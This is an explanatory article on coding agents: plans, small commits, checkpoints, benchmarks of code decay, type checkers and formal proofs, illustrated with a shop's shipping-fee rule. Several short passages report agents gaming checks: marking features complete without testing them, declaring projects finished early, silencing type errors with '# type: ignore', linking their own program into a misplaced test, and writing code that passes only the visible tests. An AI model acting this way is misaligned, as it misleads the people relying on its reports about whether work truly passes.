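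The ratings of expertise and success also overlap, because a model judged expertise partly by what the person asked Claude to verify, and the strictest measure of success required evidence such as passing tests. Someone who asks for tests may therefore get a higher rating on both without getting better software. The study doesn't compare sessions that began with an agreed plan to those that didn't, so it supports planning only indirectly.

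### When a plan costs more than it saves

On a small task, writing and reading a plan can take more time than the plan saves. Suppose, for illustration, that the owner needs five minutes to check a plan, and that correcting a finished change takes forty minutes longer than correcting the plan. Checking then saves time overall if the owner catches a serious error in more than one plan in eight. If the owner misses half of the errors, more than one plan in four has to contain one. Checking a plan can therefore be worthwhile for a new checkout but not for fixing a spelling mistake.

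A detailed plan can also contain errors. If the owner had missed the word "before" in the draft, the agent would have built the wrong rule, and a reviewer comparing the code with the plan would have found that they matched. Approval can make such an error harder to find, because everyone then treats the sentence as the owner's decision.

In *From Plan to Action*, the four models solved a total of 96 issues without a plan that they had failed with the standard one, although only 31 of these held up when Liu and colleagues allowed for chance differences between runs. In the cases they inspected, the plan called for a reproduction test, and the agent wrote a wrong one and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. These cases show that an agent can get stuck on a step it can't carry out well, which is a reason to let it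 report a problem with the plan. The models may have remembered some of the fixes from training, so this isn't proof that planning is a mistake.

The benefit also disappears if nobody reads the plan. Anthropic's guide describes the same problem with the permission prompts that Claude Code shows before risky actions, where after the tenth approval "you're not really reviewing anymore, you're just clicking through". A plan needs approval only once per task, which should help, but it takes much longer to read than a single command. At an ordinary reading speed, the average plan in the study by Abubakar and colleagues takes about four minutes to read, and the longest takes more than twenty. An owner is more likely to notice the coupon question if the agent puts its open questions and assumptions at the top.

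Anthropic recommends a plan when the developer is unsure of the approach, doesn't know the code well or expects changes in several files. For small, clear changes, it says, "If you could describe the diff in one sentence, skip the plan." A diff is a list of the lines a change adds and removes. But in its lesson for engineering teams, Anthropic makes plan mode the default starting point, so its advice isn't entirely consistent.

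The rule of thumb works well for fixing a typo or renaming a variable. It is less reliable for the shop, because "make shipping free from 50 euros" also fits in one sentence but doesn't say how to treat the coupon. The rule measures the size of a change, while the risk here comes from an unclear requirement. For a change like this, the owner can skip the full plan and ask the agent to list anything the request leaves open before it edits a file.

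## Why build in small steps and commit each one?

Once the owner has approved the plan, many developers have the agent work in a cycle rather than make all the changes to the shop at once and run the tests at the end. The agent picks one increment from the plan, builds it, and runs all the project's checks. If they all pass, it commits the result and starts on the next increment. If any check fails, it repairs the increment or goes back to the last commit.

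The order of the increments matters. If the agent begins with the 50-euro limit, express orders ship free until it gets round to fixing them. This order avoids that:

1. Give express delivery its own fee function, which charges the same as before.
2. Have the checkout pass `shipping_fee` the order value after coupons.
3. Have the invoice call `shipping_fee` with the same value.
4. Add the 50-euro limit to `shipping_fee`.

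The first three commits don't change any customer's bill, because the old function returns 490 whatever amount it receives. The fourth applies the new rule to the checkout and the invoice at the same time. The owner could stop after any of the four commits and the shop would still work.

### What a commit adds

Committing each small step gives the agent a state to return to, which running the tests alone does not. If step 3 breaks the invoice and two repairs make it worse, the agent can discard all three changes and start again from step 2, where all the tests passed. Each commit also gives the reviewer a short change to read. The fourth commit is a few lines long, so a developer can compare it with the plan without first separating those lines from the rewiring.

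The message on the commit is a record for later sessions:

```
Free shipping from 50 euros

The limit applies to the order value after coupons (owner's decision).
Express delivery keeps its own fee.
```

*Lore* (2026) proposes using commit messages systematically to pass the reasons for a decision on to future agents. A full session transcript would hold the same information but take up too much of the next agent's context window.

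Small commits also help locate faults. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that asks for steps so small that, if one is wrong, "you immediately know which change caused it".

An agent can also split its work into commits after finishing it. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) tests this by giving agents a finished change and asking them to split it into commits, with the original human history as the reference. This still gives the reviewer short changes and the next session a record. But if nobody ran the checks on the intermediate versions, some may not build, and those are of little use for going back or for finding a fault.

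### Twenty steps at 95%

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If a check after each step catches and repairs 80% of the mistakes, the chance that a step stays wrong falls to 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The chance that all 20 end up right is then 0.99^20, or about 82%.

This gain comes from the checks, not from smaller steps alone. If the agent splits every step in half and the two halves together are as risky as the original step, each half is right about 97.5% of the time, and all 40 halves succeed in only 36% of cases. Smaller steps add to the gain only if they make the work easier or the checks better. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes an agent that builds one checklist item at a time to make the work easier, since it then has to think about only one documented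 behavior at once.

The calculation multiplies probabilities, so it assumes that one step's failure doesn't make the next failure more likely, and that the check has the same 80% chance of fixing a fault whatever caused it. The first assumption does not hold for Cuadron and Gupta's agents, which failed about twice as often when they started from code with an undetected mistake.

The second may fail when the same model writes the code and the check, because both can contain the same misreading. Suppose half of all faults come from shared misreadings, and the check catches none of these but still fixes 80% of the rest. It then fixes 40% of all faults, and the chance of getting all 20 steps right drops from 82% to 54%. Asking the model several times does not reliably solve this. Liang and colleagues point out that attempts that agree may share the same misconception.

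Mohsin and colleagues asked an agent running a small open-weight model to act as a hostile reviewer and audit its own patches up to three times. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. With audits, the agent solved 184 of 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified and took more than four times as many steps as a single attempt without audits, which solved 189.

A check that used the previous version of the code did better. In another procedure, Mohsin and colleagues ran the agent's bug-reproduction tests with the patch and again without it. A test that passed both times earned no credit because it hadn't reproduced the bug. The procedure solved 264 issues with this comparison and 237 without it. A commit keeps the old version needed for the comparison, but the comparison can't detect an error when the test and the patch are based on the same misreading.

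The 80% also covers both catching a fault and repairing it, and repair may be harder. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, told agents in plain language what was failing and allowed two further attempts. Only 15.4% of the failed stages became fully correct. At that rate, the chance of getting all 20 steps right would rise from 36% to 42%. Their stages were much harder than a step that succeeds 95% of the time, so the figure doesn't carry over directly, but 80% looks optimistic for anything difficult.

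### Finding one bad commit among 64

Some faults get past every check. Suppose a customer complains months later that a large gift-wrapped order cost 4.90 euros to ship, and the shop's code has had 64 commits since the last version known to charge correctly. Going through them one by one could take 63 checks.

The `git bisect` command repeatedly halves the search instead. The agent writes a test for a gift-wrapped order and runs it on the 32nd commit. If the test passes, one of the last 32 commits introduced the fault, and if it fails, one of the first 32 did. Five more checks reduce the candidates to 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1, for a total of six checks. A history twice as long would need only one more.

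This works if every commit builds, the test is reliable and the fault stayed in the code once it appeared. A commit that doesn't build can't be tested, so Git has to try a neighboring one, and if several commits in a row are broken, the search may only narrow the fault to a group of commits. An unreliable test is worse, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half of the commits. If the test is wrong one time in twenty, all six results are right only 74% of the time.

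Smaller commits also make the search more precise. If the agent had made the same changes in four large commits, two checks would find the bad one, but somebody would then have to look for the fault in about a quarter of the work since the last good version.

### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

Commits also let an agent keep working beyond a single context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes a harness in which one agent prepares the project and another builds it over many sessions. According to AI Engineer (2026), a typical request was to build a browser or a copy of the chat program Slack.

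The first agent, called the initializer, runs once. It sets up a Git repository, a script that starts the program, a progress file and a list of features, each marked as failing. For a copy of Anthropic's own chat website, the list had more than 200 entries, as Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer* reports. The list is in JSON, a strict data format, because the team found its models less likely to overwrite it. For the shop it might begin like this:

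```json
[
  {"feature": "An order of 50.00 after coupons ships free", "passes": false},
  {"feature": "An order of 49.99 after coupons pays 4.90", "passes": false},
  {"feature": "The invoice shows the same fee as the checkout", "passes": false}
]
```

The second entry is marked as failing, even though the old code already charges 4.90, because no session has confirmed the feature yet.

Every later session begins with an empty context window. The coding agent reads the progress file and the Git history, works on one feature, commits its work, and updates the progress file for the next session. If its changes break older features, it can return to the last working commit.

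A summary by ericfode, in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists the failures that Anthropic had seen before:

- Agents tried to build too much at once, ran out of context halfway through and left broken code with no notes.
- Later sessions saw how much already existed and declared the whole project finished.
- Agents marked features as complete without trying them from end to end.

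Limiting each session to one feature addresses the first problem, and the list of failing features addresses the second. The list helps less with the third, because an agent can change `false` to `true` after a weak check. Anthropic modelled the harness on what effective software engineers do. It has since warned in *Scaling Managed Agents* that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these assumptions can become outdated. It later stopped using fixed increments when it used a stronger model.

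### Automatic checkpoints

Claude Code can also restore files without Git, because it backs them up before editing them. Each user prompt creates a checkpoint to return to, but Anthropic warns that checkpoints don't replace version control.

| | Checkpoint in Claude Code | Git commit |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Automatically, at each prompt | When the agent or developer decides, ideally after all checks pass |
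| What it covers | Files changed with the agent's editing tools | Every file added to the project's history, whoever changed it |
| Where it applies | In the session that created it | In any later session, and for anyone with a copy of the history |
| What it says about the code | Nothing | That the checks passed, if the team keeps to that rule |

The gaps in checkpoints are easy to overlook because an agent often changes files by running commands. If it deletes `invoice.py` with `rm` or rewrites prices across the project with `sed`, a checkpoint usually can't bring the old files back. The one exception Anthropic lists is files that an editing tool had already changed in the main conversation. Checkpoints also don't track most edits by subagents, the helpers that the main agent starts for part of a task. Rewinding doesn't undo creating, moving or deleting directories, and it skips files that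 are only links to another location.

Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, instead keeps its snapshots in a hidden Git repository, though these too belong to a single chat session. Both kinds of snapshot save only files, so going back to an earlier version of the code doesn't undo changes the agent made to the shop's customer database or recall wrong invoices it sent.

### Does code decay over many changes?

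A test can show that the shop charges the right fee without showing whether the code has become harder to change, so a project might get worse while every step passes. Three benchmarks measure how agents do over larger amounts of work, and some are more relevant to this problem than others.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages in total. The agent writes the first stage of each problem from scratch, then extends its own code to meet a new specification at each later stage. It starts each stage in a fresh conversation and never sees the tests.

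The researchers measured what they call structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They score each function by multiplying its cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions in it, by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total score that comes from functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Suppose the shop's checkout function has a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, and four helper functions each have a complexity of 4 and 25 lines. The checkout scores 12 × √100 = 120 and the helpers together score 4 × 4 × √25 = 80, so erosion is 120 out of 200, or 60%.

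Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The model wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options and never moved the shared code into a helper.

Human projects eroded too, but less often. In 473 open-source Python projects, erosion rose in 53% of the histories, and its average level was half that of the agents' code. The comparison is rough because each agent stage added a feature to a program that had started empty, whereas a commit in an established project may change very little.

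Most of the work in *SlopCodeBench* didn't pass its tests, however, so the paper doesn't show decay in work that passes. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at only 14.8% of the stages, and no model completed a whole problem. A mistake in an early stage counts against every later one, but the best result was still only 28.1% when tests carried over from earlier stages were excluded.

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts on three of the models, one listing bad habits to avoid and the other requiring a written plan first. With both, the code started cleaner but in most cases still got worse from stage to stage. The share of stages that passed every test fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the list and 3.6 with the plan. Neither prompt involved a person, so the plan result is weak evidence about plans that an owner corrects.

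Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, studied 100 tasks from 68 real Python projects. Each task asks agents to bring an old version of a project up to a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits further on. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent implements them. The benchmark then runs the tests, for up to 20 rounds. (The published release has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).)

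Most of the 20 models avoided regressions entirely in less than a quarter of tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. The agents worked in increments, but the rules barred them from running tests, so regressions surfaced only after each round. The result therefore shows how often small steps cause regressions when the agent can't check them, and probably overstates the problem for agents that run all tests before each commit. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is too close to half to establish a trend.

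One comparison in *SWE-CI* covers only the tasks that agents solved. On those tasks, all 20 models tended to score worse than the human developers on a maintainability index, which takes complexity into account, although 15 of them followed surface rules such as line length and naming better. This is the closest the three benchmarks come to showing that code can pass its tests and still be of poor quality. The comparison uses finished versions, so it doesn't show whether the code got worse with each round or was more complicated from the beginning.

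*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) has 48 tasks, each covering all the changes between two releases of a Python project. The original changes touched 21 files on average. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of these tasks, compared with 72.8% of the single issues in SWE-bench Verified. In the text, GPT-5.4 is the best model at 25%, but in the results table GLM-4.7 scores 39.6% with one harness and 4.2% with another. With only 48 tasks, the SWE-EVO scores are imprecise.

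In *SWE-EVO*, the tasks that no model solved combined about 15 separate changes on average, and the easiest ones fewer than two. This is consistent with each added step lowering the chance that the whole task succeeds. But Le and colleagues judged only the final version of the code, so we can't tell when things went wrong or whether the code had been getting worse along the way.

None of the three benchmarks measures how a project's structure changes when every step passes its tests. The structure could plausibly still decay, since an agent that adds another branch to a long function passes the same tests as one that tidies the function first. A developer worried about this could add a complexity limit to the checks before each commit.

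### Tests of working in stages

No controlled experiment appears to have compared agents that commit after every step with agents that commit once at the end. The closest is a study by Feng and colleagues, which tested 12 models on 61 tasks from 34 software projects. Each model worked toward the same final requirements in three ways.

| How the agent received the task | Tasks completed, average of 12 models |
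|---|---|
| All requirements at once | 40.3% |
| Requirements in stages | 51.6% |
| Requirements in stages, with reports of failures | 64.1% |

All 12 models did better working in stages than with everything at once. This may be partly because the staged runs gave the agent more turns. The experiment didn't involve commits, so it is evidence for building and checking one increment at a time, but not for committing each one. The failure reports also raised token use by 47%.

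The same study shows why the cycle runs all the checks and not only the newest. Of the requirements that had already worked, 11.4% failed at a later check. Even when an agent repaired one requirement, another was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. The checks also have to follow the path a user takes. Feng and colleagues found that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent had skipped such a check or had tested some internal part instead, such as testing `shipping_fee` in the shop without ever placing an order.

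The best-known advice on small batches for human teams comes from DORA, Google's research program on software delivery. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. It names small batches and strict version control among seven practices that help organizations benefit from AI. Pariseau, a reporter at TechTarget, writes that DORA recommends small batches in particular to teams that want to improve product performance while using AI. The reasons, according to InfoQ (2026), are better code review, less risk when a change goes live and a more stable system.

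A survey can show that teams working in small batches do better, but those teams may also be more disciplined in other ways. It also describes how people organize their work with AI, which is different from telling an agent to commit after each step. The argument about review probably applies best to agents, because a person still has to read what the agent wrote and may be tempted to skim a single 600-line change.

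Twenty commits of 30 lines contain as much code as one commit of 600, though, and somebody still has to merge them. At Anthropic, the number of merges per day grew more than tenfold, until source control became the biggest bottleneck in development and the company moved to its own version-control system.

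## Which errors does a strong type system catch?

Before each commit, an agent can also run a type checker, which looks for data of the wrong type, such as text where a number belongs. It doesn't run the code, so it needs no example inputs. In Java, Go and Rust, the compiler checks types and doesn't turn the code into a runnable program until it passes. Python programmers can add a separate tool such as mypy, and JavaScript programmers can use TypeScript, a version of the language with types.

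### Cents and euros

The shop's `shipping_fee` counts in cents, but so far it accepts any whole number. A developer can give cents a type of their own:

```python
from typing import NewType

Cents = NewType("Cents", int)

def shipping_fee(total: Cents) -> Cents:
    return Cents(0) if total >= 5000 else Cents(490)
```

Suppose the agent later builds a gift-card page that counts in whole euros:

```python
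order_value = 50  # euros
fee = shipping_fee(order_value)
```

Without the new type, the function would read 50 as 50 cents and charge 4.90 on an order that should ship free. With it, mypy finds the mistake in three steps:

1. It records that `shipping_fee` takes a value of type `Cents`.
2. It works out that `order_value` is an `int`, an ordinary whole number.
3. It compares the two at the call, finds that they don't match, and reports the line with the message `incompatible type "int"; expected "Cents"`.

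Every test of `shipping_fee` would still pass, because the error is in the code that calls it. Only a test that goes through the gift-card page could catch this, whereas the type checker checks every call in the project. But the checker compares only types, so it accepts both `total > 5000` and `total >= 5000`: each compares two numbers and gives true or false.

| Mistake in the shop | Type checker | Test |
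|---|---|---|
| The gift-card page passes euros as cents | Rejects it, if cents have their own type | Fails if it uses the gift-card page |
| The code reads the coupon's value on an order without a coupon | Rejects it, if the type says that the coupon may be missing | Fails if it uses an order without a coupon |
| `shipping_fee` now needs the country, but the invoice doesn't pass it | Rejects it | Fails if it creates an invoice |
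| An order of exactly 50 euros pays shipping | Accepts it | Fails if it uses exactly 5000 cents |
| The 50-euro limit applies before the coupon | Accepts it | Fails if it uses the 55-euro order with the coupon and expects 4.90 |

A developer could turn the coupon mistake into a type error by giving the order value after coupons its own type. The type checker would then reject a call that passes the amount before coupons. But this only works if someone has already noticed that the two amounts differ, and that person could write a test instead.

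An agent can also get past the checker without fixing anything. It can write `shipping_fee(Cents(50))`, which corrects the type but leaves the amount wrong, or silence the error with the comment `# type: ignore`. By default, mypy also doesn't check the bodies of functions without type annotations.

### Sending compiler errors back to the model

Coding agents usually write code freely and read the compiler's errors afterwards. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) measured the effect of this feedback on models with no other tool. They gave 16 models, from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, 699 programming tasks in C. Each model first wrote every program in one attempt. In the second setup, the harness compiled each program and, if compilation failed, returned the code and the error message to the model, for up to five rounds.

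Giving models a compiler raised the share of their programs that compiled by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. On the tasks where the compiler helped, syntax errors fell by 75% and undefined references, such as calls to a function that doesn't exist, fell by 87%. Some small models with a compiler did better than larger ones without one.

Kjellberg and colleagues conclude that the feedback didn't change what the programs do, but they ran no tests. They judged this by how closely each program resembled a reference solution, and a shipping function with `>` in place of `>=` would resemble the reference almost perfectly despite the bug. C also has a fairly loose type system, and neither of the two kinds of error that fell sharply is strictly a type error. The study therefore shows that models can use a compiler's messages to get code to compile, but it provides little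 evidence about strong types.

Compiler errors can help a model even when it has hardly seen the language before. In January 2026, Willison (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a program in NanoLang, a newly released language. The program didn't compile, so he gave it to Claude Code, which read the compiler's output and the project's example programs and got it working.

### Blocking type errors as the model writes

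A language model writes code one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running the model chooses one according to those probabilities. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a check to each choice. If no correctly typed program could begin with the code so far plus the chosen token, the software sets that token's probability to zero and chooses again.

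An ordinary type checker can't do this, because it is designed for finished programs and would reject nearly every half-written line. In one of the paper's examples, the model has written `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` accepts only text and `num` is a number. Without the check, CodeLlama 34B completed the call with `num` unchanged, which doesn't compile. With the check, the software searches for operations that turn a number into text and finds `.toString()`, so the model can continue with that. In the shop, the same method would stop a model from closing the bracket after `shipping_fee(order_value`.

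The study tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. When the models wrote without constraints, 94% of the compile errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. The type check cut compile errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP, averaged over writing new functions and translating existing ones from Python.

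Correctness improved much less. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by 3.5% for new functions and 5.0% for translations, relative to unconstrained writing. The results for Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval help explain why. Only 17 of its 636 new functions (about 2.7%) failed to compile, but about 20% failed their tests. Turning every function that didn't compile into a correct one would have fixed only about one failure in eight. The model's pass rate rose from 79.6% to 81.8%, close to the most the method could have achieved.

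The gain was larger, 37.0% on average, when the models had to repair programs that didn't compile. These programs all started out failing, which left much more room for improvement.

A type error sometimes points to a gap in the logic. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor, but the function returned nothing for some inputs. The type check forced the model to add a final line, and it added `return 1`. The type rule required only that the function return a number, and the model chose 1. If a shipping function had a forgotten case, a model could satisfy the same rule by returning the wrong fee.

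The check can also lead a model to start code it never finishes. When it stopped CodeLlama 34B from calling a sorting function on a number, which has no such function, the model converted the number to text and then kept adding operations without finishing the line. With the check, writing a solution took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, so a developer can't simply add it to a model that runs on a provider's servers. All six models are also old. Mündler and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer type errors on such short tasks, and expect the method to be more useful for harder tasks and less common languages.

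### Errors that stop a program

In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) analyzed a much larger set of errors, drawn from solutions that seven models had written to 1,651 contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. They collected the 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed while running and had a language model sort the errors by cause.

| Language | Failed to compile | Crashed while running |
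|---|---|---|
| C | 12,304 | 9,135 |
| C++ | 9,953 | 5,605 |
| Java | 6,996 | 8,279 |
| Rust | 23,416 | 11,038 |
| Total | 52,669 | 34,057 |

Rust accounts for 44% of the compile errors, which the researchers attribute to its stricter checks. It also has the most crashes, so a strict compiler doesn't guarantee that a program runs to the end. The crashes don't make Rust less safe than C, because Rust stops a program that reads past the end of a list, while C may let it continue with whatever is in memory. These figures aren't simple error rates, because failed programs could get up to two more attempts.

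All the models in this study made basic mistakes, including undeclared variables, missing imports and simple type mismatches. A compiler reports these immediately, and an agent that could run one would probably fix most of them. The models got little or no feedback, and most are small or old. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are among the larger ones.

Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran normally but gave the wrong answer, because recognizing those requires a judgment about what the program should do. The collection also lacks programs that took too long. It therefore doesn't show what share of models' mistakes a compiler catches, even though 61% of the errors in it are compile errors. For example, an agent's program that wrongly charges shipping on a 50-euro order compiles and doesn't crash, so it wouldn't appear in the collection.

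### Do agents work better in typed languages?

None of several comparisons from 2026 shows that typing makes a consistent difference to whether an agent's finished program works. Many developers believe strict types help because the compiler gives the agent quick and precise feedback on the whole program. Others argue that type declarations use tokens and that agents waste time satisfying the checker.

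#### A small version of Git

In *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, Endoh had Claude Code with Opus 4.6 build a very small version of Git, first with four commands and then with four more. He tested 13 languages in March 2026, and tested Python and Ruby a second time with a strict type checker. Each of these 15 setups had 20 trials of two phases, for a total of 600 runs. The table shows some of the averages.

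| Language | When it checks types | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | While running | $0.36 | 73 s |
| Python | While running | $0.38 | 75 s |
| Go | Before running | $0.50 | 102 s |
| Rust | Before running | $0.54 | 114 s |
| Perl | While running | $0.55 | 130 s |
| Python with mypy | Before running | $0.57 | 125 s |
| Scheme | While running | $0.60 | 131 s |
| TypeScript | Before running | $0.62 | 133 s |
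| Ruby with Steep | Before running | $0.84 | 187 s |

Ruby, Python and JavaScript were the cheapest and fastest. Python with and without mypy is the most informative comparison because the language stays the same. Adding type checking raised the cost by half and the time by two thirds. But Perl and Scheme, which check types only while a program runs, cost more than Go and Rust, so typing can't fully explain the differences. Endoh, who helps develop Ruby and warns readers of that bias, also lists the amount of training data and the difficulty of each language as possible causes.

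Only three of the 600 runs failed their tests, two in Rust and one in Haskell, both strictly typed languages. Endoh says this may be a coincidence. Luu looked into the trial and found that the test setup had caused the Rust failures. One test looked for the finished program in the wrong folder, where there was nothing to run. An agent working in Go worked around this by placing a link there to its own program. From then on, that test ran the Go program whichever language was being tested. The Rust runs passed every test when scored on their own program.

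Two other tests would pass regardless of the value they were meant to check. One passed whether or not the new commit pointed to the right parent. Many programs also passed despite leaving out large parts of the specification. These flaws weaken the correctness results more than the cost figures, but a program may have cost less because it was incomplete.

#### Two larger programs

Luu ran a larger comparison in August 2026, using Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol at medium and ultra effort. The tasks were Zstd and Pandoc, as in Luu's comparisons of testing techniques. On Zstd at medium effort, the common dynamic languages, which check types only at run time, tended to be cheaper and more correct than the static ones. At ultra effort the results were mixed, and a couple of static languages did best.

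Neither static nor dynamic languages had a clear advantage on Pandoc, where Luu scored the programs on held-out tests. Luu had predicted with 60% confidence that static languages would do somewhat better at ultra effort, and afterwards leaned towards calling that prediction wrong.

Individual languages often did well or badly for reasons that had little to do with typing. At medium effort, 36 of the 40 Zstd decoders in Clojure failed at least one test because agents used a conversion that doesn't accept byte values above 127. Clojure did much better on Pandoc. Coding agents also built the test setup, which had faults such as very old compilers for some languages and extra restrictions on others. Luu had more than 100 of these faults fixed and expects others remain. The results are evidence against the claim that one kind of language is always better, but two tasks are too few to rank particular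 languages.

The scores also don't reflect that some strict compilers prevent most memory errors. A quick check of the Pandoc programs found memory errors in every C version and in all but one of the C++ versions. One program read past the end of its data when a table in the input broke off halfway. Rust's compiler rules out most such errors unless the programmer switches the protection off. Luu estimates that finding and fixing the memory errors would make the C and C++ programs cost much more than the Rust ones, even though the errors had barely affected the test results.

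#### Tokens spent on compile errors

*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) compares how many tokens agents use in different languages. Five models attempted the same 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, a strictly typed language that relatively few people use. The agents could run all the tests. Accuracy barely depended on the language, except that the small model Gemma did much worse in OCaml.

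On the same problem, every model used clearly more output tokens in OCaml than in Python, from 1.28 to 1.69 times as many. Results for Java and Rust varied more between models. GLM-5.2 used 34% more tokens in Java and 57% more in Rust than in Python, while Gemma showed no clear difference from Python in either.

The researchers also ran every version of a program that an agent saved while working. When Gemma got stuck in OCaml, 92% of its failed versions didn't compile. On one problem, it kept the same method throughout and repeatedly made the same type errors, sometimes resubmitting an earlier attempt unchanged. Once it had identified the error, the same method passed every test. The checker had been rejecting how the model wrote OCaml, so the work spent on those errors didn't improve the method.

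Wu and colleagues point to models' unfamiliarity with some languages. A large public collection of code contains about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, but only 12 gigabytes of Rust and even less OCaml. That fits Endoh's results for Perl and Scheme, and Luu also found that popular languages tended to do better. Familiarity doesn't explain everything, since Python with mypy cost more than plain Python, and GLM-5.2 needed more tokens for Java despite all the Java code available. Still, a model's familiarity with a language seems to matter more than whether the language has static types.

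Luu thinks these problems are too small for a working programmer to learn much from, and objects to the prompt's instruction that only the visible tests mattered. In the Pandoc comparison, agents that didn't know about the held-out tests often wrote code that worked only for the visible ones.

#### One company's repairs

Few comparisons cover ordinary work on an existing project. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) measured the share of commits in one company's codebase that were fixes. With Claude Opus, the share was 48.4% for commits mostly in Python and 41.7% for those mostly in TypeScript. With a GLM model that the company ran itself, the shares were 86.8% and 63.3%. Fixes were less common in TypeScript, the typed language, with both models, but neither difference is statistically significant, and changing the model made a much bigger difference than changing the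 language. The Python and TypeScript code may also do different jobs, some harder to get right than others.

These results give the shop little reason to move from Python to another language. Adding mypy would make the agent's work somewhat more expensive, but it would catch mistakes like the one on the gift-card page, which the existing tests might miss.

### Simple types and clear failures

Experienced programmers have changed their minds about types since they began working with agents, though not all in the same direction. Willison wrote in February 2026 that he may be coming round to them after more than 25 years. He had resisted because writing out types slowed him down, which matters less when an agent writes the code. His argument is about the programmer's time, and he doesn't claim that agents make fewer mistakes with types.

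Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, likes strict type systems, but *In Support Of Shitty Types* (Ronacher, 2025) reports that his agents did worse when he added type checking to their loop. They first got the code running, discovered the type errors much later, and then filled the context window with repairs. Checking after every edit used even more of the context window. The models had to guess at very complicated TypeScript types. Go worked much better because its types are simple and a program with a type error doesn't compile.

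He gives no figures, and models have improved a great deal since August 2025. Six months later, Ronacher said in *A Language For Agents* that he often used JavaScript where he would once have chosen Python, because agents did much better with TypeScript. He now prefers types written in the code over types a tool has to infer, since an agent often reads a few files without running any tool. He also wants a single command that an agent can run to check whether everything is fine. TypeScript falls short here because code that fails the type check can often still run, which may lead an agent to treat the task as finished.

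Developers can fix that last problem in the harness by adding a hook that runs the type checker and the tests before each commit and blocks the commit if either fails. The hook then blocks code with type errors even if that code would run.

### Proofs as stricter types

No ordinary type can express that orders of 50 euros or more ship free, but a formal proof can. In formal verification, someone states a property in a mathematical language, and a person or a model writes a proof that the program always has it. A small program called a proof checker then confirms every step. In Lean, one of these languages, the shop's rule might look like this:

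```lean
def shippingFee (total : Nat) : Nat :=
  if total ≥ 5000 then 0 else 490

theorem ships_free (total : Nat) (h : total ≥ 5000) :
    shippingFee total = 0 := by
  unfold shippingFee
  exact if_pos h
```

The theorem states that the fee is 0 for every total of at least 5000 cents, and the last two lines prove it. If the agent had written `total > 5000` in the function, no proof could succeed, because the statement would be false at exactly 5000. A test at 5000 cents would also catch this error, but someone would have to think of testing that amount. Lean treats the theorem as a type and the proof as a value of that type, so checking a proof is a form of type checking.

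Agents can work with a proof checker much as they do with a compiler. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs suit language models particularly well because a model can write nonsense without doing harm. The checker rejects the proof and the agent has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

The main obstacle to formal verification used to be the amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project from October with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and had to patch some of them before the proofs could succeed.

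The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each library has small test programs that pass these inputs to its code. A proof covers every input within its stated limits, including those a fuzz test never tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

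The proofs are about the compiled code, so they also cover any errors the compiler made in translating the source code. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) gives their length as 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives it as a billion. Nobody could check that many lines by reading them, so confidence in the result depends on the proof checker.

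The guarantee is strong, but it covers only these test programs, each running as a single thread on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. A program that uses the same library in another way may still crash. The proofs also don't show that a library computes the right results. A shipping function that charged every customer 4.90 would pass such a proof because it would never crash.

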